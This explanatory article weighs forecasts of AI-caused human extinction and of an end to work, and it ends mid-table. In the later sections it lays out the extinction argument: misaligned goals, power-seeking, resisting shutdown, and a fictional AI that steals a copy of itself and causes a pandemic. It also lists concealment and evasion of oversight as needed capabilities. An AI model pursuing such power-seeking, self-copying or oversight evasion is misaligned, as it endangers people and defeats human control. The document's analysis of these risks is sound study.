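# Forecasts that AI will end humanity or end work: what they rest on and how to weigh them

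## What the two forecasts claim

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do tasks that otherwise require human thought. Its best-known products today are general-purpose systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which write text and programs and increasingly operate computers on their own. People who build or study these systems disagree widely about where the technology will lead. The forecasts at the two extremes are that AI will soon end humanity and that it will permanently free everyone from work.

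The extinction forecast reached a wide public in 2023, when hundreds of AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed it. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) finds this paradoxical, since few people pursue the technology harder. The statement included no probability or date, but several prominent people have since offered one or both.

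### The statements

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote in the post, which Fortune (2026) quotes, that AI's own builders "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their makers intend even when those systems are smarter than they are, replied publicly that AI "could kill all humans". He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*).

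In a follow-up reported in the International Business Times article *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, Hubinger said that current models pose a low risk. He fears superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task, and he expects it to come from AI systems that build better AI systems. The BBC noted, in a report that MyJoyOnline republished, that he did not explain how such a system would wipe people out.

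Nate Soares went further in October 2026. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on alignment. When an interviewer asked him whether humans might not be around in ten years, he answered, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point", according to Business Today. He told the same interviewer that he does not regard the outcome as inevitable, Mint reports in *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*.

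The shortest deadline comes from Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he put the chance that AI ends his listeners' normal lives within a year at "maybe 20 percent", "because you are dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage". *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a second figure from the lecture, something like a coin flip's chance of an AI takeover if developers took "the most rapid trajectory". By takeover Christiano means a state in which systems with their own goals effectively decide what happens in the world, and a person who tries to stop them is practically powerless. The Polish report *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (Spider's Web, 2026) gives that definition and also records his admission that he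 has no model from which to derive a reliable probability.

The best-known forecaster of the end of work is Elon Musk, the head of Tesla. "My prediction is that work will be optional," he told an investment forum in Washington in November 2025, adding that this would happen in 10 to 20 years. He compared having a job then to growing vegetables at home instead of buying them, which is more trouble, but enjoyable for some people. He says a "universal high income" would support everyone. Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be optional*, traces the phrase to a conference in 2024 and notes that Musk gave no details of how the system would work. The Lithuanian broadcaster TV3 reports in *„Nustojau taupyti pensijai"* that he brought up universal high income again in January 2026.

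### The five parts of a forecast

A checkable forecast has five parts. The event is what will happen, worded precisely enough that two people would agree on whether it did. The deadline is the date by which it will happen. The probability is how likely the event is to happen by then. The condition is anything that must come true before that probability applies, and a forecast with a condition is called a conditional forecast. The scope is the set of people the event covers.

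| Speaker and date | Event | Deadline | Condition | Probability | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | September 2036 | None stated | Over 10% | Everyone |
| Soares, October 2026 | Humans are no longer around | October 2036 | None stated | Over 50% | Everyone |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Death, enslavement or collateral damage ends normal life | November 2027 | None stated | "Maybe" 20% | "You", the listener |
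| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | None stated | Developers take the fastest route | About 50% | Humanity as a whole |
| Musk, November 2025 | Work becomes optional | 2035 to 2045 | None stated | None stated | None stated |

The percentages in the table are for different events, so they can't be compared directly. Christiano's 20% within a year covers a much wider event than Hubinger's 10% within ten years. If an AI system wrecked the power grid but everybody survived, that would arguably count as Christiano's event but not Hubinger's. Christiano also told the audience that an AI accident is the most likely reason most of them will die. That remark only ranks causes of death, and when there are many possible causes, the most likely one can have a probability well below half.

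Musk's statement is the least specific. Work is already optional for anyone with a large enough fortune, so the claim has no clear meaning unless it specifies who it covers. His wording doesn't show whether he means Americans or everyone, and "my prediction" could mean a probability of 60% or 99%.

Conditions matter because of a simple multiplication. If only superintelligence could cause the extinction in question, then

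P(extinction within ten years) = P(superintelligence within ten years) × P(extinction within ten years, given that superintelligence arrives in that time).

Soares co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superintelligence made with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. For someone who accepts that thesis, the last factor is close to 1, except in cases where superintelligence arrives just before the deadline. His "more than 50%" is therefore mostly a forecast that somebody will probably build superintelligence by 2036. A reader who agreed with Soares about the danger but expected superintelligence to take forty years would give a low probability of extinction in the coming decade.

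The probabilities in these forecasts are degrees of belief, because there are no past cases of AI ending a species from which to calculate a frequency. Such beliefs are usually tested by calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. Forecasters usually start with a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases, and the base rate, which is how often the event occurred within that set. To estimate the chance of rain on a day in April, a forecaster looks at past Aprils. With AI, the choice of class strongly affects the estimate. "New technologies" includes no case of human extinction, while "species that met a more capable competitor" includes many species that died out.

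Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has put the risk at 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz argues in The Irish Times that the estimates differ so much because nobody has a clue, and that they therefore carry little information about the world. The spread does show that most of the forecasters must be far off, but it doesn't show which ones, and it is no reason to treat the risk as zero.

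### What "the end of humanity" can mean

People who work on AI informally call these estimates p(doom), the probability that AI brings disaster. Scribner notes that some speakers use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The deadline and conditions also vary, so one person's p(doom) of 20% can be a milder claim than another's 10%.

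Extinction here means the death of every human being, so a disaster that leaves a few thousand survivors does not count. Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, treat the loss of control as a stage that would plausibly lead to extinction by either of two routes. AI systems might kill people on purpose, for instance to stop them from building a rival machine, or people might die as a side effect of systems pursuing goals that have nothing to do with human survival. Both routes begin after control is lost, so someone can accept that humans would lose control and still doubt that extinction would follow. The broader term existential catastrophe covers extinction and any equally permanent loss of humanity's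 prospects, including disempowerment.

Biological humanity could also end without anyone being killed. Machine successors might take over as people had fewer and fewer children, or people might choose to live on as uploaded minds, hypothetical working copies of a human brain in a computer. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, from Second Thoughts, quotes Hinton as saying it is conceivable that "humanity is just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence." His remark fits this kind of succession as well as it fits mass killing. None of the statements in the table is about such an ending. A forecaster who wants to include it must first decide whether an uploaded person counts as a survivor.

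### What "the end of work" can mean

The mildest form is chosen leisure, in which pay rises, people take part of the gain as free time, and those who still want a job can find one and live on it. Musk describes a stronger form, optional work with a guaranteed income, in which wages no longer matter because everyone receives money or goods in some other way. A third form is joblessness without income, in which machines take over the jobs and nothing replaces the wages. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, as Axios recalls in *Amodei on AI* (2025). That is a forecast about employment, and the people who lost those jobs might or might not have anything to live on.

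Permanent leisure is a lasting state in which people live well without needing to work. It differs from unemployment without income, and from full automation, in which machines can do every job better and more cheaply than people. In *AI*, Pueyo imagines a world where machines do all the work and finds that the hardest question is still unresolved, namely how much money each person should have when nobody earns any by working. Samuel Solomon, a labour economist at Temple University, raised a similar question about Musk's forecast in an interview with Rogelberg. He expects AI to keep creating wealth but is unsure who will share in it.

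### How the claims change in retelling

Within a day of Hubinger's post, reporters were combining his number with Coxon's deadline. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opens with three Anthropic researchers warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". Only Coxon had given that deadline. Hubinger's ten years run to September 2036, and Samuel Marks, the third researcher, had spoken of "the next few years" and of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Raw Story's *AI whistleblowers sound blaring alarm for end-of-decade doom* (2026) repeated the combined version. A day later, the headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, joined Hubinger's number to Coxon's date and credited both to Coxon, although Chen's summary keeps the two men's claims separate. The Irish Times reported a more than 10% chance that all humans die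 by the next football World Cup, and credited the forecast to a "whistleblower".

If a 10% risk over ten years is spread evenly, it comes to about 1% a year, or a little over 4% by the end of 2030. Changing the forecast to "10% by 2030" therefore more than doubles the risk for that period. Hubinger may not spread the risk evenly, since his worry depends on when superintelligence arrives, but he wrote nothing that puts all of it in the first four years.

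Smaller edits also changed what Hubinger had claimed. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, rounded "over 10%" down to 10% and added a condition, "without proper safeguards", that was not in his post. In a PBS NewsHour conversation transcribed by Twin Cities PBS, "I personally" became "We think". Hubinger had written "we" one sentence earlier, but only about the possibility. He gave the number as his own estimate, as NDTV pointed out in *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?*.

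With Amodei, the event changed when others reported his estimates. In September 2025 an Axios interviewer asked him for his p(doom). He said that he hates the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". Axios defined p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity. *Behind the Curtain* (2025), also from Axios, had already applied that definition to his earlier estimate of 10% to 25%, though his actual words, quoted by Scher and colleagues, were "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". A Windows Central writer then reported the 25% as the chance of AI "dooming us all". When the extinction debate broke out a year later, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gave the 25% in Amodei's own words, but listed it directly after other people's extinction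 estimates.

Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) sorts the ways the future could go very badly into catastrophic misuse by humans, loss of control over AI, and the concentration of power in a few hands. People could survive any of these. Amodei's two numbers also add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a middling future. He was probably conveying a mood, mostly optimistic but seriously worried, and he did not forecast a 25% chance of extinction.

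News coverage altered Christiano's forecasts in 2023 and again in 2026. In a 2023 podcast he gave a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead and, separately, close to a 50-50 chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level. Fortune's *AI has a '10 or 20% chance' of conquering humanity* (2023) reported both. The Independent's headline on the same interview, *ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'*, left out the condition that AI first reach human level, and Futurism's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* gave only the top of the range. In 2026, two reports added deadlines he had not given to the coin flip from his Toronto lecture. Wilkins's opening line put it within "the next year or so", and Head Topics' *Paul Christiano Warns of High AI Accident Risk* put it within three years. Antena 3's *Avertismentul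 unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that he had called the risk of a takeover within three years "high", but that was a separate remark.

Slovenske novice's *Strokovnjak za umetno inteligenco prenehal varčevati* changes both forecasts. Its headline turns Soares's "more than 50%" into a certainty that AI will kill everyone within ten years. The article also replaces Musk's universal high income with a universal basic income, which usually means a regular unconditional payment from the state and does not guarantee that anyone will live well on it.

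### The premise they share

Both forecasts start from AI that is more capable than people. In Bateman and Soares (2025), *Will AI Kill Us All?*, Soares says the leading companies did not set out to make chatbots and are aiming for AI that exceeds people "in all mental tasks". *The Problem*, from his institute, MIRI, starts from the same aim and does not rule out that the companies will achieve it within a year or two. Musk asked the 2024 conference what would give life meaning once computers and robots "can do everything better than you". He has also put the risk that AI destroys humanity as high as 20%.

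Extinction also requires that people lose control of the machine and that this loss kills everyone. Permanent leisure instead requires that people keep control, that robots become cheap enough to do physical work as well, and that the proceeds reach everyone. The two outcomes exclude each other, so anyone who puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 50% must give all other futures combined, including permanent leisure, less than 50%.

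Klainerman rejects the premise, arguing that AI systems improve towards objectives that people set for them and that nothing so far shows they can invent new concepts or keep improving themselves without human help. If he is right, permanent leisure becomes less likely, because a few kinds of work that machines cannot do would be enough to keep many people in jobs. The danger would also shrink, but by less. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026, as quoted by CBS News, that an AI need not exceed every human ability to become very dangerous: "it just needs to surpass enough of them".

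## How earlier forecasts of both kinds turned out

Economists and computer scientists have predicted the end of work since at least 1930, and predictions of runaway technology are even older. Several of these forecasts had deadlines that have passed or soon will, so anyone can check them.

### A fifteen-hour week by 2030

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes made two forecasts for the next hundred years, which have turned out very differently. People usually remember only one of them. Keynes predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high within the century. He also expected the struggle for subsistence to be over, or nearly over, by then. He thought most people would still want some work to feel content, so they would share out what remained in three-hour shifts or a "fifteen-hour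 week". He assumed that there would be no important wars and no important increase in population.

Keynes's growth forecast has held up well. Output per hour of work is about eight times its 1930 level, according to a figure from the economist Robert Gordon cited in *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025). Output per head has probably grown a little less, because people took part of the gain as shorter hours. The American working week fell from 47 hours in 1930 to just under 39 in 1970 and has changed much less since. If roughly the same share of the population works, output per head should be about 6.6 times its 1930 level (8 × 39/47). This rough estimate is well within Keynes's range.

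Keynes's forecast of a 15-hour week, or 780 hours a year, is failing. Dasdan cites a historical series by Huberman and Minns in which annual hours in industrialised countries fell from over 3,000 in 1870 to about 1,800 in 2000, with hardly any decline after the 1970s. Workers around the world now typically work 1,350 to 2,200 hours or more, and even the low end of that range is about 70% above Keynes's figure. Dasdan's source is a preliminary working paper with second-hand numbers, but small corrections to them would not come close to closing the gap.

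Keynes's forecast of a fifteen-hour week by 2030 also required hours to fall faster than they had in the previous century. Full-time American employees worked 69 hours a week in 1830 and 47 in 1930, when he wrote. Another 22-hour drop would have brought the week to 25 hours by 2030.

Keynes's conditions failed, since a world war followed within the decade and the world's population has roughly quadrupled. But the growth he forecast arrived anyway, so the failed conditions don't explain why the leisure didn't. One explanation, in Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, is that the well-off captured most of the productivity gains after 1980. A better defence of Keynes than the failed conditions is that he was speculating. He wrote only that a fifteen-hour week "may put off the problem for a great while", although economists, as Dasdan notes, usually read the line as a prediction.

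Like Keynes, Musk predicts that machines will produce plenty and infers that people will no longer need jobs. Keynes was right about the plenty but wrong about the jobs, so even very strong evidence that AI will make the world richer is not by itself evidence of permanent leisure.

### Machines that can do any job

In 1964 a group of American academics and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum on the "Triple Revolution", their name for simultaneous upheavals in automation, weapons and human rights. They argued that computers joined to automatic machinery would produce almost without limit while needing less and less human labour, and they wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income. Musk now makes a similar prediction and proposes a similar remedy. The memorandum set no deadline for the end of work, so it can't strictly be called wrong, but American employment has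 more than doubled since.

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. He predicted a specific event by a specific date, and he was wrong. In 1985 no machine could clean a house, teach a class or hold an ordinary conversation.

Simon was wrong about the technology itself, while Keynes was roughly right about the economy's productive power but wrong about what people would do with it. A forecast of permanent leisure can fail in either way.

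### The end of the human era

The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge made the best-known dated forecast of humanity's end. In a 1993 paper for NASA, he wrote that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) identify three mechanisms in Vinge's paper: technological progress keeps accelerating, intelligent machines eventually design better ones in an "intelligence explosion", and competitors rush to build such machines because the first to succeed has so much to gain.

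Vinge's thirty years ran out in 2023, and the human era had not ended. On the natural reading, he was wrong about the date. But he forecast that people would have the *means* to create superhuman intelligence, and a sympathetic reader could argue that the chips and methods of 2023 qualified. He also wrote in the same paper that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, so his latest date has not passed.

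It is also unclear whether Vinge was forecasting extinction. Klainerman traces today's extinction warnings to an earlier Vinge essay, from 1983, but in the passage Klainerman quotes, Vinge predicts only a world that "will pass far beyond our understanding", which could happen without anyone dying. Most older forecasts about AI concern the arrival of very capable machines, and very few predict human extinction by a date that has passed. The historical record is therefore much better evidence about when people expect powerful AI than about what it will do to them.

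### Ninety-five dated predictions

A handful of famous forecasts is a poor sample, since people tend to remember the ones that went badly wrong. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a larger sample. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) searched the literature from 1950 onwards and collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for a machine with human-level mental abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range and the 50% year if the predictor gave one. Phrases like "during this century" required judgement.

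The predicted dates were often fifty years apart, but the most common range put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as 34 of the 95 predictions (about 36%) did. A common explanation is that a date that far off makes the predictor's work seem relevant while protecting them from being proved wrong during their career. The fifteen predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, and found little support for it. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

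Research on expertise had given reason to expect poor performance. Experts do well when they get quick feedback on their guesses, as weather forecasters do, and someone who predicts AI in twenty years gets none. People estimate fairly well how long a large amount of ordinary engineering will take, but they are bad at predicting when somebody will have a necessary new idea. Anyone who extrapolates computing power to a date for AI therefore has to show that only engineering remains, and many of the forecasters in the database skipped that step.

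Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked like amateurs'. Grace (2016) discovered, in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, that this finding came from a spreadsheet error. Their data had no column for who was an expert. They apparently used a column that recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, where "expert authority" was one of the possible entries. As a result, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks appeared among both the experts and the non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

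Armstrong also sorted the predictions by the predictor's field, and AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* reports the result. Among people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead. The figure was 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. The groups are small, but they clearly differ, and the people who had chosen to work on AGI were the most likely to expect it soon.

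That could mean they knew more, or that people who expect AGI soon are the ones who go to work on it. AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's article, considers the second explanation plausible and adds that optimistic predictions are more likely to get published, though it still regards AI predictions as potentially fairly informative. Donald Michie's 1970s survey of computer scientists supports the point about publication. It covered many more people than the published predictions of the period, and most respondents seem to have expected human-level AI to arrive after 2014, which was right.

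*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), a follow-up study, examined five well-known cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference, the field's founding event. It found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement.

When Musk says 10 to 20 years, or Soares doubts that people have a decade, the number alone should carry little weight, because AI forecasters have been predicting similar timespans since the 1950s. But the old failures don't show that today's dates are too early. The database ends in 2012, and the forecasters in it had nothing close to today's systems to extrapolate from. In September 2026, as Klainerman recounts, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Armstrong and Sotala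 advised greatly increasing the uncertainty of any predicted date, which means taking both earlier and later arrival more seriously.

### Exponentials and S-curves

Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement about such forecasts to people's views of history. Their oldest example is the American historian Henry Adams. He extended the pattern of doubling in coal output to human thought, and predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil makes a similar argument from computer chips and puts the "singularity", his name for the fusion of human and machine intelligence, in the mid-2040s.

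Adams and Kurzweil both extrapolate exponential growth, in which a quantity increases by the same percentage in every period. Many technologies instead follow an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. Early data fit both curves about equally well, so the forecaster has to choose one, and that choice largely determines the forecast. Kurzweil agrees that single technologies follow S-curves but argues that a new technology with a steeper curve replaces each one, so progress as a whole stays exponential.

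Sceptics' forecasts have also failed this way. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a persistent critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%. In the United States it is now about 92%. Modis had offered the number as a loose illustration, but he still could not tell from the curve where use would level off.

Fisher and Severini suggest thinking of progress as a race between bottlenecks and innovations. If bottlenecks multiply faster, technology stagnates. If innovations do, growth feeds on itself and something like the singularity becomes possible. They cite a finding by Bloom and colleagues that research productivity halves roughly every 13 years, which favours the bottlenecks. They argue that anyone who forecasts an AI transformation with certainty has to be sure that machines can be intelligent at all, that the historical pattern will continue and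 that growth will stay exponential.

That is a lot to prove, but only someone who claims certainty has to prove all of it. Someone who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe needs those assumptions only to be plausible. Fisher and Severini discuss selected cases and don't count successes and failures, so they can explain how a forecast like Adams's goes wrong but not how often such forecasts fail.

### Six ways to get a base rate

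In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff tried to estimate priors for superhuman AI, meaning probabilities to hold before considering any arguments specific to AI. He placed superhuman AI in six reference classes and measured what had happened in each. He asked how likely it is to cause human extinction, and separately what share of the resources now available to people it would come to control. AI control of resources need not be a disaster, since people might do well in a world that AI largely runs.

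These are his weighted averages for the first fifty years of superhuman AI:

| Reference class | Human extinction | AI control |
|---|---|---|
| New species more capable than the existing ones | 6.7% | 6% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 14% |
| Defects in consumer products | 2.3% | No estimate |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 31% |
| Other alleged extinction threats | 0.005% | No estimate |
| Governments and companies | No estimate | 20% |

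The highest extinction estimate is more than a thousand times the lowest, and the choices made within each class affect the estimate nearly as much as the choice of class.

One comparison treats AI as a new intelligent species. About half of all species of megafauna, the very large animals, died out soon after humans reached them, so if humans are the only relevant case, the extinction rate is 50%. But the other great apes are intelligent too, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, they have never wiped out another species. Averaging over eight species of great ape lowers the rate to about 6%, and averaging over 450 species of primate lowers it to 0.1%. Speed also complicates the comparison, because the megafauna extinctions took thousands of years. Freitas-Groff gives half the weight to the possibility that AI would do an equivalent amount of thinking within fifty years.

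For inventions he listed past technologies that somebody at the time could reasonably have feared would end humanity. None did. That doesn't make the estimated risk zero, because a short run of survivals is also what one would expect from a modest risk. He starts from a standard statistical assumption for cases with little data, the Jeffreys prior, and after *n* threatening inventions without an extinction it gives

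P(extinction from the next one) = 1 / (2 + 2*n*).

Dividing the history of invention into nine categories gives a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone, while dividing it into 81 separate inventions gives 0.6%. The record also rules out only very high risks, since humanity would have had about a 1% chance of surviving all nine categories even if each had carried a 40% chance of killing everyone. Freitas-Groff treats his main estimate from this class as roughly an upper limit, because it ignores the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have already survived.

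None of the six classes consists of failed prophecies of doom. Such a class would almost inevitably give a rate of zero, because nobody would be left to record a correct prophecy. The closest class in his exercise is other alleged extinction threats, including asteroids, exploding stars and biological attacks, for which he used calculated risks that are tiny. He thinks these probably understate the risk from AI, because killing everyone by accident is very hard and a system pursuing goals might do it more easily. On the other hand, scientists know from studying asteroids that a large one could cause human extinction, and nobody has comparable evidence about AI.

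Combining the classes gives an average extinction risk by 2070 of between 0.03% and 4%, depending on how the same data are averaged. The lower figure is a geometric mean, which very small estimates pull down, and the higher is an ordinary average, which a few large estimates pull up. For AI control, the corresponding averages are 16% and 26%. These are much higher because humans, companies and governments have taken over a great deal without eliminating everyone else. But the control figures measure a share of resources for species and the chance that a technology transforms society for inventions, so 26% is not the probability of an AI takeover.

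These figures are much lower than the public forecasts. The ordinary average of Freitas-Groff's classes is about a 1% chance of extinction in the first ten years after superhuman AI exists. Hubinger gives at least 10% and Soares at least 50% for the decade to 2036, though superhuman AI might not arrive by then. Freitas-Groff writes that most of the classes do not support a greater than 50% chance of doom. They don't support dismissing the risk either, since a 4% chance that everyone dies would be enormous by the standards of any other technology.

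### Whether AI belongs in any of these classes

The case for starting from base rates comes mostly from research on judgement. Freitas-Groff cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who argued in 1993 that forecasts based on similar past cases are usually more realistic than forecasts based on the details of the current one. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner found that the best forecasters usually start from a base rate and then adjust it. Past cases can also test a theory. Many arguments about AI assume that intelligent agents tend to seize resources because they are intelligent. If so, intelligent animals should do the same, and mostly they haven't.

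Critics call this use of past cases "reference class tennis", because each side can keep choosing the comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff partly agrees, but answers that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person needs to reach a high estimate. In his data, that comparison is the effect of humans on other animals.

The deeper objection is that AI able to replace all human thought has no precedent. Every earlier invention was a tool that still needed people to do the thinking. When machines took over one kind of work, people could move to tasks that machines couldn't do, but a machine that could do all mental work would remove that option. If that's right, neither the failure of Keynes's forecast of a fifteen-hour week nor humanity's survival of its earlier inventions is much evidence about AI. Freitas-Groff himself grants that superhuman AI is "in a real sense unprecedented".

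Klainerman, who has doubts about self-improving AI, draws the opposite lesson from the same novelty. He writes that such a system has "no known counterpart in the physical world", and he thinks the people who predict one should explain how it could work. Both sides have a point, but novelty alone doesn't make extinction or permanent leisure more likely. It weakens both the comforting comparisons and the frightening ones. Humans are designing AI, for example, whereas mammoths did not design the humans who hunted them.

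The base rates still determine how strong the specific arguments must be. To raise a 4% chance, or odds of 1 to 24, to 50%, a forecaster needs evidence that is 24 times as likely to appear if AI is going to kill everyone as if it is not. Starting from 0.03%, the evidence would have to be more than 3,000 times as likely.

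## The theoretical argument for extinction

People who put the probability of extinction far above those base rates rely mainly on an argument about how a superintelligence would behave. It has five steps:

1. Someone builds a superintelligence.
2. Its goals differ from what people want.
3. It gains enough power to act on those goals.
4. Human survival gets in the way of the goals, or the system disregards it.
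5. Nobody survives.

The best-known version is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. They say little about when anyone might build superintelligence. The reviewer in *Book Review*, who otherwise agrees with them, would insert "probably" before "dies". MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond soon and aggressively.

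### Which steps Yudkowsky and Soares argue for

They argue that someone will eventually build superintelligence. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recounts their reasons: the companies trying to build it stand to profit, AI could speed up AI research, and no law of physics keeps silicon minds less capable than biological ones. MIRI writes in its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* that it would not be surprised if superintelligence took two or five years to arrive, but would be surprised if it took more than twenty.

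They also argue that such a system would have goals. Developers create a modern AI system by running a training program, rather than writing it line by line. The program adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from the numbers how it will behave in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares use the word "goal" to describe behaviour, not emotion. They describe the chess program Stockfish as "wanting" to win because it defends its pieces, lays traps and wins. They expect any training that rewards success to produce this kind of behaviour. MIRI adds that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as pursuing a goal.

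They argue by analogy with evolution that the goals would be the wrong ones. Natural selection favoured ancestors who survived and reproduced, yet people crave ice cream and crisps. Training that rewards helpfulness might likewise produce a system whose strange aims only happen to make it look helpful during training. Kraus objects that no engineer supervised evolution, while AI developers can stop the process, test the system and change it. The analogy shows that a selection process can produce goals nobody intended, but not how often careful developers would fail to notice them.

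The claim that alignment is too hard for today's engineers also rests heavily on analogies. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to building space probes, whose defects often show up only after launch; to running nuclear reactors, where a reaction can outpace the operators; and to computer security, where an intelligent adversary looks for every gap. Kraus replies that other comparisons are more comforting, since today's systems descend from fairly harmless chat assistants. He also thinks AI systems might help solve alignment before they become dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system clever enough to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust.

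That answer depends on a sharp break between systems weak enough to study safely and the first one strong enough to kill everyone. If there is such a break, methods that developers tested on the weak systems could fail on the first strong one. If capabilities grow more smoothly, each generation of systems could help make the next one safe. Kraus finds that the authors don't make clear why they expect the break. A commenter on MIRI's essay *The Problem* similarly complains that its case depends on very fast progress.

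Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, split the step from goals to power into two questions: whether AI systems would seek power and whether they would get it. The case that they would seek it rests on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. His thesis, quoted in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, is that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. Money, computing power and not being switched off are useful for almost any purpose, so a system could want them without hating people.

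Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the machine would win, and they liken the conflict to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. They point out that computer chips switch far faster than neurons fire and that an AI system can copy itself in minutes. They make the threat concrete with a three-chapter story about an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself, causes a pandemic and eventually remakes the planet. The story shows that one sequence of events is coherent, but not that it is likely. Kraus also finds the story implausible in places, because almost nobody in it tests, regulates or even suspects the AI. People could make a takeover harder at each barrier that Sable gets past, for instance through better security at AI companies.

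The argument is about future systems. According to Scribner, the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing a loss of control. Scribner lists what they would still need: much better long-range planning, concealment, evasion of oversight, access to real-world systems and resistance to being shut down.

MIRI argues that a machine that had defeated humanity would kill everyone because most of the goals it could have, and most of the worlds it might try to create, are incompatible with human life. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that people would tend to die "as a side effect".

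A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* accepts that an AI takeover could well involve billions of deaths, but puts the chance of that nearer 50% than 99%. The commenter guesses that killing humans would gain an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Developing industry at full speed would make the Earth unlivable for humans, but keeping it livable would probably delay the AI by about a month. An AI that cared even slightly about people might accept such small losses. One that didn't care at all would not, so this objection depends on some concern for people surviving training. Billions of deaths would also fall short of extinction.

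### Carlsmith's six factors

Yudkowsky and Soares do not attach a probability to each step. Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, did so for a closely related argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). His argument is about what he calls APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems. These beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would let them do. They need not be superintelligent.

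Each of his probabilities assumes that the premises before it are true, so their product is the probability that all six are true by 2070. The last two columns below show how the 5.1% total changes when one probability changes and the others stay the same.

| Premise | Probability | Running product | Total if 10 points lower | Total if 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
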